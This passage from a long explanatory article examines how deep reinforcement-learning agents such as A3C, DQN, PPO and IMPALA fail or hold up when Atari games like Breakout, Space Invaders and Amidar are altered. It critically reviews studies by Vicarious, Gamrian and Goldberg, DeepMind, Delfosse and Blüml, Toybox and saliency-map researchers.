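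The spreads make the averages less certain than they look. Kansky and colleagues give standard deviations but don't specify in the caption whether these are across test episodes or training runs. If they are across training runs, with two for A3C and five for the Schema Network, the Schema Network's lead over the better A3C version is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical error of such a difference) on Offset Paddle and about 1.4 times on Juggling. If they are across many episodes, the averages are more precise but still describe only two trained A3C agents. The Schema Network's lead on Offset Paddle is therefore probably real, but the exact size of A3C's failure is unknown.

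Using the best two of five A3C runs favored A3C if the runs that did best in training also transferred best. But the agents trained for only 200,000 frames. The programmer John Carmack gives the standard for Atari research as 200 million frames in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), which is a thousand times as many and more than a month of continuous play. This comparison is rough, because Vicarious's game may be easier to learn than Atari's, and Kansky and colleagues say that in the test with negative bricks they trained both systems until neither improved further. Still, A3C's scores on the altered versions come from agents with less than an hour of play, and they may not show how agents trained for weeks would do.

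The two systems also trained on different games. This doesn't obviously favour the Schema Network, which trained on half as many frames and on a smaller version of the game, so even the standard layout was unfamiliar. But the systems also differ in the form of the input, the learned model, and the use of a planner that works out new actions during the test. The experiment is decent evidence that the Schema Network as a whole generalizes better than A3C, but it can't show which difference is responsible.

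### Space Invaders, with both baselines

Vicarious did publish figures of the kind missing for Breakout when it tested its own version of Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind bunkers. The table in its post covers the original game and three variants, and includes scores for random play. The best possible score on the original is 50. The last two columns below show each system's score minus the random score.

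| | A3C | Schema Network | Random play | A3C above random | Schema Network above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 | 46.5 | −8.65 | 52.85 | 55.15 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 | 45.4 | −9.19 | 43.69 | 54.59 |
| Double Alien | 6.06 | 10.7 | 0.58 | 5.48 | 10.12 |
| Single Alien | 6.94 | 9.7 | 7.45 | −0.51 | 2.25 |

Random play loses points on the original game, so subtracting its score makes A3C's lead larger than 44.2. The share of that lead that A3C kept when the bunkers moved is

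$$\frac{34.5 - (-9.19)}{44.2 - (-8.65)} = \frac{43.69}{52.85} \approx 0.83$$

The Schema Network kept 99% of its advantage over random play. In the text of its post, Vicarious gives the random score on the original game as −9.8 instead of −8.65, perhaps from a separate batch of games, and with that figure A3C kept 81%. With either figure, A3C lost somewhat less than a fifth of its advantage. That is a real weakness, since a person would hardly notice the change, but it is much less severe than the failure Vicarious describes, in which agents are "confused and unable to recover". The change is also milder than the one in Offset Paddle, because it moves the bunkers and leaves the player's own ship where it was. Raising the ship would be a closer equivalent.

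On the variant with a single alien, A3C's score falls from 44.2 to 6.94, mostly because the variant offers few points, and a player can pick up most of those by luck. Random play gets 7.45 and the Schema Network only 9.7. Without the random-play baseline, A3C's fall would look like a collapse. A3C shows no skill on this variant, but the variant is a poor test of skill. If each average comes from 30 games, the number Vicarious gives for the Schema Network on the original game, then A3C is indistinguishable from random play, and even the Schema Network is not clearly better than random play. The variant with two aliens is more informative, and there A3C's lead over random play is about half the Schema Network's.

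Vicarious doesn't report how long it trained A3C on Space Invaders or how many training runs the scores come from. These scores also can't replace the missing Breakout scores, because the games and the changes are different. But they make it risky to conclude, as the post does, that A3C fails completely on variants.

### Did entity inputs help A3C?

In the paper, Kansky and colleagues counted A3C's gain from the entity channels as support for such inputs. In its post, Vicarious called the gain "only a minor improvement" and used it to argue that agents need an entirely different kind of representation. Both descriptions fit the scores, since the channels helped on only two of the four layout variants.

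If A3C failed because it couldn't pick out the objects in the image, giving it labels for those objects should have removed most of the failure. A large gain from the labels would therefore support this simple version of the pixel-pattern explanation, while a minor gain would count against it. With two runs per average, the experiment can't settle whether the gain was large or minor.

The Schema Network's rules apply anywhere on the screen, but A3C received its labels as image layers that marked the paddle's pixels at particular positions. If Vicarious used a network like DeepMind's, with most of its weights tied to fixed screen positions, a raised paddle would have activated weights that training had never adjusted for a paddle. The labels could have identified the paddle correctly, and A3C could still have had no learned response to a paddle at that height. This outcome fits both explanations,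 because the network's responses depended on position and the paddle's height had never varied in training.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the A3C test on Vicarious's variants. In the study closest in subject, Gorodetskiy and colleagues tried only their own schema-based agent on the two-ball game. They ran DQN only on the standard game, in a single training run, to show that it needed many more steps to reach the same score, so their work doesn't show whether model-free agents collapse on an altered game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) includes zero-shot tests on Breakout, but these are between the variants that Atari built into the cartridge.

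Repeating the experiment would not take much work, since Vicarious has released the code for the games. The most useful additions would be A3C's score on Standard Breakout, a random player's score on every variant, and the results of all five training runs.

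## Do agents trained to high scores fail on altered games too?

The A3C agents in the Vicarious experiment had played for less than an hour, so they may have failed on the variants because they had not learned much. A fairer test is to train an agent until it plays well, record its score on the original game, and then alter the game. Researchers have since run this test on Breakout and other Atari games. Strong agents' scores often collapse too, but some changes barely affect them, and some agents' scores fall much less than others'.

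### Shapes in the background of Breakout

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained A3C on Atari's Breakout, and their setup reached scores above 400. They then drew extra shapes on the screen but left the rules of the game and the movement of the ball as they were. They made four versions:

- Constant Rectangle has a rectangle the size of a brick in a fixed place.
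- Moving Square has a square that moves to one of three fixed places every 1,000 steps.
- Green Lines has green lines of different sizes in the background.
- Diagonals has diagonal lines on the left side.

A person would hardly need to adjust to any of these, although the green lines sometimes hide part of the ball. Gamrian and Goldberg tested an A3C agent that had reached 302 points after 43 million training frames, 215 times as many as Vicarious gave its A3C agents. It scored 3 with the rectangle, 2 with the green lines, and 0 on the other two versions. Delfosse and Blüml later measured random play at about 1.3 points on Atari's Breakout, so the agent had lost practically all its skill. The figures seem to come from one test game per version, but luck can't explain a fall from 302 to 3 or less on all four.

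Weak training therefore can't be the general explanation. These failures are also easier to interpret than those on Middle Wall or Random Target, where A3C would have needed to aim in a new way. In these games, the moves that had earned 302 points would have earned them again. Gamrian and Goldberg concluded that the network relies heavily on the images it receives and hasn't necessarily learned the game's concepts. But Breakout's background never changes during normal training, so a lack of variation in training would explain the result equally well.

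### Retraining the agent, or translating the screen

Gamrian and Goldberg then checked whether the trained agent at least had a head start in learning the altered games. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training on the new game from the old weights. In one setting, they copied all the weights and let all of them change. In another, they replaced the output layers with random weights. In two more, they froze the first three convolutional layers and either copied the later layers or gave them random weights. They trained each setting three times, for 60 million frames per run, and compared the results with agents trained from scratch.

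No fine-tuning setting beat training from scratch. At best, fine-tuning took as long. On Constant Rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while fine-tuned agents struggled to pass 200. Gamrian and Goldberg attributed this to overfitting: A3C had learned the details of the original game so closely that they hindered fine-tuning. They also called the result consistent with the earlier Pong experiments on Progressive Networks, although retraining every weight had worked well there.

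Their own remedy leaves the agent as it is and changes the image. A second network, $G$, translates each screen $t$ of the altered game into a matching screen of the original, and the agent chooses its action from the translation:

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid G(t); \theta)$$

The policy's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. To train $G$, Gamrian and Goldberg used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They had no matching pairs of screens to learn from, only two separate collections, which they gathered by running untrained agents. A translator trained only to produce realistic images could turn every input into the same convincing Breakout screen. So they trained two translators, $G_1$ from the altered game to the original and $G_2$ back again, and required that a round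 trip restore the image:

$$G_2(G_1(t)) = t, \qquad G_1(G_2(s)) = s$$

where $s$ is a screen of the original game. If $G_1$ lost the position of the ball, $G_2$ would have no way to put it back.

| | A3C alone | A3C with translated screens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving Square | 0 | 300 |
| Green Lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

With the same weights, the agent now scored at least 300 points, up from 0 to 3. It had therefore kept its ability to play, and had failed because of how its network processed an unfamiliar screen.

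The remedy is less reliable than it appears from the table. Gamrian and Goldberg picked the version of the translator with which the agent scored best on the altered game, which pushes the scores up. The scores also depend on the type of GAN. On Constant Rectangle, the agent reached 399 with the type they had chosen and 26 with the other type they tested.

The translated screens often had missing or smudged bricks, and in some frames the ball was missing too. The agent still scored at least 300, even though it couldn't cope with one extra rectangle the size of a brick. The effect of pixel changes on its play therefore depends heavily on which pixels change.

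Gamrian and Goldberg also tested a bigger change, between levels of the Nintendo racing game Road Fighter. An agent from the same family as A3C scored over 10,000 on the first level and 0 on each of the next three, where the road and scenery look different. It scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050 on those levels when the screens were translated. Some of the shortfall arose because the translator turned the colourful bonus cars red, so the agent avoided cars it should have collected.

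### The variants on Atari's own cartridges

Researchers who design their own variants may unintentionally pick ones that make an agent look bad. The DeepMind paper *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* avoided this by using the variants that Atari's designers had put on the cartridges to keep human players interested. There are 32 versions of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road.

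The 24 versions of Breakout combine three choices. The paddle is either normal or a quarter narrower. The rules are the standard ones, a timed game in which the player clears one wall as fast as possible, or "Breakthru", in which the ball passes through bricks, destroying them without bouncing. Finally, the player can steer the ball in flight, can catch it, faces an invisible wall, or has none of these changes.

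The team trained Rainbow-IQN, a much improved descendant of DQN, for 200 million steps on the basic version of each game, then tested it on the game's other versions without further training (zero-shot). Because even a well-trained agent may score low on a hard variant, they also trained a separate agent from scratch on each variant for 200 million steps and expressed each zero-shot score as a percentage of that agent's score.

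Zero-shot transfer worked best on Breakout, where the basic agent occasionally beat the specialist, including on some timed versions. Timed Breakout has the same physics as the basic game but shows the seconds elapsed in place of the score. The specialists did surprisingly badly on it, so a percentage above 100 partly reflects their poor play. Still, the basic agent kept playing well when the numbers on the screen had a different meaning, possibly because the digits change all the time in normal play and it had already learned to ignore them. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent had no such training in ignoring a rectangle.

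On most variants of the three games, the basic agent scored below the specialist, often by a wide margin. To find out which changes mattered, the team used analysis of variance, a method that compares the differences between groups with the ordinary variation within them:

$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}} / df_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{within}} / df_{\text{within}}}$$

$SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the squared variation in scores associated with one design choice, such as paddle width, and $SS_{\text{within}}$ is the variation between agents on the same variant. Dividing by the degrees of freedom, $df$, adjusts for the number of independent comparisons behind each sum. An $F$ near 1 means the choice makes no more difference than chance. For zero-shot scores on Breakout, $F$ was 477 for rules, 182 for paddle width and 178 for extra abilities and the invisible wall.

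Combinations of changes affected performance beyond the separate effects of each change, with an $F$ of 31. For example, a narrow paddle might hurt the agent's performance much more under one set of rules than under another. The team concluded that such interactions are a large part of why agents transfer poorly to variants with several changes at once.

The huge figure for the rules needs some discounting because the team ran this analysis on raw scores. The three sets of rules offer different numbers of points, so the rules would affect the scores of even an agent that played all of them equally well. The agents were also the best three from a search over training settings, and the team acknowledges that this choice may bias the results.

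Fine-tuning worked better here than it had for Gamrian and Goldberg. After 10 million more steps on a variant, a twentieth of the specialist's training, the basic agent usually beat both its own zero-shot score and an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The two studies used different algorithms, and Rainbow-IQN often started with a useful score on the new variant, while A3C started with almost nothing.

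### Why an easier game makes a better test

Atari's designers meant most of their variants to be harder. A player with a narrower paddle will miss more balls however well they understand the game, so a lower score can reflect either poor adaptation or a harder task. Comparing the agent with a specialist trained on the variant helps separate these explanations only if the specialist plays well.

Delfosse and Blüml solved this problem by making games easier, or at least no harder. If people play the altered game as well as before, or better, an agent's lower score can't be due to added difficulty. The source code of the games is proprietary, so their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It can stop the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, hold the ice floes in Frostbite still, or move the shields in Space Invaders by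 a pixel. Delfosse and Blüml tested 32 of its more than 200 changes on 17 games (they mention 30 changes in one passage, but list 32).

An easier game can still be unfamiliar, though. Cars never park in normal Freeway, so an agent has never had to walk around one. Simplified games therefore rule out difficulty as the cause but don't separate the pixel-pattern explanation from the training-variation explanation. Some simplifications also remove the agent's main source of points. Delfosse and Blüml mention that agents in Kangaroo prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the baby. Without enemies, such an agent may recognise everything on the screen and still score nothing, because it learned a different goal from the one the designers intended. Delfosse and Blüml read the drops in score as proof that agents rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They have more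 direct evidence for some games, such as agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong, but a lower score alone doesn't prove that an agent uses a shortcut.

### Scores after 200 million frames

The study covers six agents that learn from pixels, all trained for 200 million frames. Four belong to the DQN family: DQN itself, C51, i-DQN and MDQN. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, are closer to A3C, since they learn a policy together with an estimate of value. Delfosse and Blüml tested each agent for 30 games per version and report the average of the middle half of the results, so that a few freak games don't distort it. They measured the effect of a change as

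$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play on the same version, the baseline that Vicarious had left out for Breakout. A value of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play.

In one altered Breakout all the bricks are red, and in the other the paddle and ball are red. PPO scored 391 on the original and 4 with the red paddle and ball. Random play scored 1.31 and 1.00 on the same two games, so PPO's margin over random play fell from 389.69 to 3, a change of $(3 - 389.69)/389.69$, or −99%. The last column below gives this change for all six agents.

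| | Original | Red bricks | Red paddle and ball | Change with red paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 | −98% |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 | −97% |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 | −97% |
| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 | −95% |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 | −99% |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 | −75% |

Scores fell as badly with a red paddle and ball as they did in Gamrian and Goldberg's tests, even though these agents had far more training. Red bricks did much less harm, except to i-DQN and C51. The DeepMind team had similarly found that agents trained on Breakout with an invisible wall scored about as well as those that could see it. Most of the agents in the colour tests apparently depend on the paddle and ball, as a good player should, but don't respond to them properly in a new colour. PPO receives greyscale images, so for that agent, at least, a new colour is only a change in brightness.

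None of these studies raised the paddle. HackAtari changes Breakout's colours and adds forces that pull on the ball, and Atari's cartridge only makes the paddle narrower. The closest test to Vicarious's is Space Invaders with its shields moved three pixels to the side. PPO lost 19% of its lead over random play, about the same as Vicarious's A3C lost when the bunkers moved up. IMPALA lost 29% and DQN 91%, so the size of the failure depends heavily on the agent.

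### Which agents lose least

IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from pixels, but it still lost more than half its lead over random play on 10 of the 15 games that Delfosse and Blüml also had people play. The published scores confirm that count, though it includes Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 on the altered version. Bowling counts as a loss because random play scored 90 on that version.

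Despite these losses, IMPALA's average over all the altered games stayed above the level of professional human players. In Breakout, for example, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still had 76 points, about two and a half times the professional's 30.5. But the professional set that score on the original game and would probably score more on a simplified one, so "above human level" is a generous description.

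It isn't clear why IMPALA does better. Delfosse and Blüml suggest that it may be because IMPALA corrects for outdated experience, plays many games in parallel and updates more smoothly. They argue elsewhere that the choice of architecture matters more than the choice of algorithm, and IMPALA has a more elaborate network than DQN. But they contradict themselves about PPO, which has the simpler network according to their main text and an IMPALA-style one according to their appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO fell to 4 points in Breakout while IMPALA kept 76. They also had to run IMPALA with different software from the other agents. SCoBots, agents that receive objects instead of pixels as input, had the smallest overall loss, about 20%.

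Agents can also score higher when a game is made easier. In the shooting game Star Gunner, holding the flying enemies still raised DQN's score from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000. Delfosse and Blüml write in their abstract that agents "systematically" fail on simplified games, but the results in their own table don't support so strong a claim.

### The comparison with people

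The human study was meant to show that the simplified games really are simpler. Delfosse and Blüml analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who completed it online, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Their main text mentions 134 without explaining the difference. Each person played one of 15 games, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of scored play on the original and 15 minutes on the altered version.

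People's scores rose strongly on 11 of the games and moderately on two more. In Freeway with the cars stopped, people went from 17.7 to 35.8 crossings, while DQN went from 27 to 0 and PPO from 31 to about 8. In Frostbite with the floes held still, people went from 1,373 points to 7,540, while DQN went from 5,431 to 198. In Breakout, the red paddle and ball made no clear difference to people, who scored 8.35 before and 10.31 after, with wide margins of error. IMPALA still scored seven times as high as people on the recoloured game, so the comparison is a poor measure of who plays better.

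The comparison is less even than it looks, for reasons that mostly favour people:

- Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.
- People could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were frozen.
- The sample instructions for Freeway told the player that all the cars had stopped, which no agent could know in advance.
- Beginners with 8 points in Breakout have little to lose, and Delfosse and Blüml deliberately recruited no professional players.

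They also chose the 15 games because most agents did worse on them while people were expected to cope. The study is therefore good evidence that such games exist and are easy to find, but it can't show how often a random change to a game would make an agent fail. Delfosse and Blüml list it as a preprint that they presented at workshops in 2025.

People did worse on two games. In Bank Heist, where extra police cars chased the player constantly, their average fell from 269 to 242, a small change given how much individual scores varied. Every pixel-based agent tested fell to 0. The extra police did not make the game simpler, although Delfosse and Blüml point out that successful robberies paid more. In Ms. Pac-Man, a different maze cut people's scores from 997 to 674, a loss of 37% after subtracting the score from random play. The agents lost between 67% and 98%. Delfosse and Blüml suggest that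 people were tired by then, since the game is demanding and most players had already slipped a little between practice and the first scored round. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze, which would be a milder form of the overfitting they found in the agents.

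## What does a trained agent react to on the screen?

Scores alone don't show what an agent responds to, so researchers have also examined how the network turns a screen into an action, and have edited the game to see what the agent does. The network's design and Breakout's geometry each suggest a way a raised paddle could defeat an agent like A3C. Kansky and colleagues didn't analyse the inside of their network, so the two worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how such an agent could fail. They are not findings about why Vicarious's agent failed.

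### Why a shift in position can upset the network

In a network like A3C's, the convolutional filters respond to a paddle at any height, but each weight in the fully connected layer after them applies to only one position. Training changes a weight only when a filter responds at that weight's position, and a paddle that stays in one row produces no response in the other rows.

Suppose a screen has two rows of four pixels. The paddle is two adjacent lit pixels, so it can be on the left, in the middle or on the right of either row. To keep the ball out of the calculation, suppose it always comes down in the middle. The network has one filter, which adds two neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. When the paddle is on the left of the lower row, that row's pixels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the filter's outputs are 1, 0, 0. The upper row is empty, so its three outputs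 are all 0. Wherever the paddle is, the filter gives 1 at that position and 0 at the other five.

The second layer multiplies each output $f_i$ by its own weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The total $z$ sets the probability of moving right, and otherwise the agent moves left:

$$z = \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the weights started as small random numbers and the agent then trained with the paddle always in the lower row. Afterwards they might look like this:

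| Position of the paddle | Weight, lower row | P(right), lower row | Weight, upper row | P(right), upper row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Right | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

In the lower row the agent plays sensibly. It usually moves right when the paddle is too far left, and left when it is too far right. In the upper row it moves almost at random and leans slightly the wrong way. A3C's learning rule explains why the upper weights never improved. After a move to the right, it changes each weight by

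$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\hat{A}\,(1 - P(\text{right}))\,f_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant, the learning rate, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage. After a move to the left, $-P(\text{right})$ replaces the bracket, but $f_i$ remains. In the upper row $f_i$ was zero at every step, so the weights there kept their random starting values, and a thousand times more training would not have changed them.

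This small network fits both explanations of A3C's failure. Its responses are tied to particular places on the screen, as they would be under the pixel-pattern explanation. But if the paddle had sometimes appeared in the upper row during training, the same rule would have pushed the upper-row weights towards 2 and −2 as well, as expected according to the training-variation explanation.

In Breakout the ball crosses the rows just above the paddle, so training does change the network's weights for those rows, but mostly in response to the ball. A raised paddle could therefore trigger a reaction that the network learned for something else, which may be worse than a random one. It is also only roughly true that a filter detects the paddle at any height. In DeepMind's 2013 network the filters move in steps, so neighbouring cells of the final 9 by 9 grid are eight pixels apart on the shrunken screen.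 A shift of a few pixels puts the paddle partway between two cells and changes how strongly each filter responds.

### Where a raised paddle has to meet the ball

Moving the paddle up also changes where it has to be. Suppose a ball falls at $v_y$ pixels per frame while moving sideways at $v_x$. A paddle that is $k$ pixels higher meets the ball $k/v_y$ frames earlier, and in that time the ball would have moved sideways by

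$$\Delta x = k\,\frac{v_x}{v_y}$$

The meeting point is that much closer to where the ball came from.

Suppose the ball is 30 pixels above the usual paddle line, at horizontal position 20, and moves 3 pixels right and 2 pixels down each frame. It reaches the usual line after 15 frames, at position 65. If the paddle is 4 pixels higher, the ball reaches it after 13 frames, at position 59. The paddle extends 4 pixels to either side of its centre. A policy that has learned where balls on this path usually land moves the paddle to 65 and waits. The paddle then covers positions 61 to 69, and the ball passes 2 pixels to the left of it. A policy that keeps the paddle under the ball all the way down has its centre at 59 when the ball arrives, provided the paddle can move 3 pixels a frame. This policy would also have the paddle in the right place at any other height.

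On the standard game both policies earn the same points, so nothing in A3C's training favours the one that survives a change of height.

This can't fully explain Offset Paddle, though. With the paddle raised by 4 pixels, a steeper ball, moving 1 pixel sideways for every 2 down, would meet it only 2 pixels from the old landing point, and the waiting paddle would catch it. Vicarious's paddle consisted of thirty pixels, so if it was two pixels thick, it was fifteen wide. Centred on the old landing point, it would miss only balls that move nearly twice as fast sideways as down. A waiting policy should then catch a fair number of balls, unless it habitually caught them near the paddle's edge. An agent that waits at the old landing point would also arrive in time and stand slightly too far along the ball's path, while an agent with untrained weights would move in ways that have little to do with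 the ball. A record of the paddle's position each time the ball came down would show which of these was happening.

### The tunnel story and how Toybox tested it

The best-known claim about what an agent understands in Breakout is that DQN's tunnel-digging was far-sighted. In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN on 49 Atari games. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described some of its strategies as "surprisingly far-sighted", citing Breakout, where DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could get behind the bricks and knock them out from there. PBS reported that the research team hadn't thought of this strategy. It also reported that DQN failed at games that need planning and foresight, such as Ms. Pac-Man, according to DeepMind's Volodymyr Mnih. That failure fits poorly with the claim that DQN's Breakout strategy was far-sighted.

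DQN made tunnels, but it is harder to establish whether it aimed for them, because the Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari's original program and gives researchers no practical way to rearrange the bricks and let the agent play on. In *Toybox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote Breakout so that a researcher can stop the game at any moment, edit its state and resume it. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in a longer paper also called *Toybox*, added Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms, and scores and rankings on their versions were close to those on Atari's, except in Space Invaders, where their version has only the first level.

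Foley and colleagues tested two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. On the ordinary game, the first averaged 407 points and the second 777, out of a possible 864 for clearing two walls. Both were strong players, unlike Vicarious's A3C agent. In each test the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and the researchers repeated every condition 30 times.

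One test started the ball in each of 72 directions, 5 degrees apart. Both agents did well, although their scores varied a great deal. The agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once from every starting angle, presumably except the horizontal ones, where the ball bounces from side to side forever and no player can score. It sometimes had trouble with vertical launches because it kept hitting the ball with the exact centre of the paddle, so the ball went straight up and down without breaking any more bricks.

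The angle test is evidence against these agents having memorised a few fixed trajectories, but weaker evidence that they could handle new ones. The ball bounces at many angles during normal play, so the agents may have seen most of the tested angles before, just not at the start of a game. An agent that catches the first ball can also send it back at an angle it has seen in training.

Foley and colleagues also tested whether the agents aim for tunnels. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed only one more hit. An agent that sought out tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on where it was. The agent with 10 million steps of training mostly sent the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one with 50 million mostly sent it to the central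 column, wherever the tunnel was. When only one brick was left on the whole screen, the agents again hit it quickly in some positions and slowly in others, with no clear pattern. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels.

Tosch and colleagues later described the same behaviour in a PPO agent. It cleared one central column very quickly, then took longer over the column just left of it and some bricks on the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about equally long.

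These tests suggest how an agent can dig a tunnel without aiming to, though they don't show that DQN did so, since they used other agents and another algorithm. An agent that keeps sending the ball to the same column will eventually break through there, and the points that follow will reinforce the habit. Someone watching the game couldn't tell this habit from a deliberate strategy unless the tunnel was somewhere else.

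In Amidar, another Atari game, enemies move in fixed loops, and an agent trained against them survives well. Tosch and colleagues replaced the loops with other kinds of movement and started the enemies close to the player. The agent still did well at first, because it immediately used its few jumps over enemies. When they also removed the jumps, the agent died quickly under every kind of movement except the loops it had trained on. They concluded that such agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised their paths.

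### Moving the tunnel under a saliency map

Another way to study an agent is to ask which pixels affect its output. A saliency map answers this with a heat map over the screen. One common method blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. If $z(I)$ stands for the numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities on screen $I$, and $I'_{ij}$ is the same screen with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$, the saliency of that pixel is

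$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether a saliency map that highlights a tunnel in Breakout shows that the agent is aiming there. They used Toybox and an agent trained with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update the weights together. They started from a screen on which the tunnel was highly salient and mirrored the wall from left to right. The game is symmetrical, so an agent that had learned to look for tunnels should respond to the mirrored tunnel too. The saliency pattern didn't carry over to the mirrored screen, even when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle to keep everything in the same relative position.

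Sliding the wall to the right strengthened the saliency on the tunnel, and sliding it to the left weakened it. The researchers concluded that saliency depended heavily on location. A fully connected layer would produce such a result, because it has separate weights for the left and right of the screen. If this agent also tended to tunnel through one particular column, as the PPO agents did, it would have had little training on tunnels elsewhere.

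Atrey, Clary and Jensen's Breakout test covers the saliency map more than the agent's play, because they did not measure whether the agent steered the ball towards the moved tunnel. In Amidar they measured both the maps and the play. The score display at the edge of the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, although the score has no effect on the game. They froze the display, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals, or filled it with random numbers. The maps hardly changed, but the agent played differently and often died early. The random and reset displays did the most harm. The correlation between the loss of reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 depending on the change, and only one value was statistically significant. So the agent did react to the score display, but the maps were almost no use for predicting when that reaction would harm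 its play.

Blurring is part of the problem because it produces images that the game could never show, and there is no reason to expect a network to behave sensibly on them. Moving a wall in Toybox, however, produces a screen that shows a possible state of the game.

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps for game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. The researchers offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour in 40 of them, but provided further experimental evidence for only three. For one of those three, the evidence was just more saliency maps from further runs of the same game.

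### Brick colours and four learning algorithms

The later paper *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this criticism by combining saliency with changes to the game. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average. All four algorithms used the same network design, with three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units.

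Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and divides it backward among the units that produced it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ in the previous layer contributed to it. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The procedure repeats this down to the pixels. Beylier and colleagues then added up the relevance of the pixels in each object (the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score) and averaged the totals over the same 50 screens for every agent. They call this average the agent's attention to the object.

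Early in training, before scores improved much, attention shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms (DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO). Then they diverged. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, and A2C and PPO agents with about 20%. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached around 400 points, so this difference could not be seen from their scores.

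The team then recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average over ten games. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, which means that they lost nearly everything. A2C and PPO stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changes a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm suffered measurably. The damage therefore depended on which part of the screen changed. Gamrian and Goldberg's A3C agent, by contrast, collapsed when they drew a single extra rectangle, so an agent that ignores new brick colours can still be vulnerable to a new shape.

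The difference between the algorithms may come from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse many times during training. A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. Beylier and colleagues suspected that a large buffer gives extra weight to rare events tied to particular arrangements of bricks, so they trained DQN agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 entries. Attention to the bricks was around 25% with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. The agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This experiment is better evidence for the buffer's role than the comparison between algorithms, which also differ in many other settings, though it rests on three agents per buffer size. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there.

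The result may not extend far beyond this set of agents. In Delfosse and Blüml's tests, DQN did no worse with red bricks than with the normal ones, so DQN agents are evidently not always sensitive to brick colour. Their agents were trained with different settings, and the new brick colour may have been different too.

The percentages also depend on the method. Bricks cover far more of the screen than the ball, which may inflate their share, although this affects every algorithm equally because the screens are the same. In a custom version of Pong, three other saliency methods assigned more than 60% of the saliency to the empty background, but the main differences between the algorithms also appeared with all three. The method behind the percentages can only assign relevance to objects that the researchers labelled in advance. It cannot measure whether an agent uses a relation between objects,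 such as the distance between ball and paddle, which a good Breakout player needs.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

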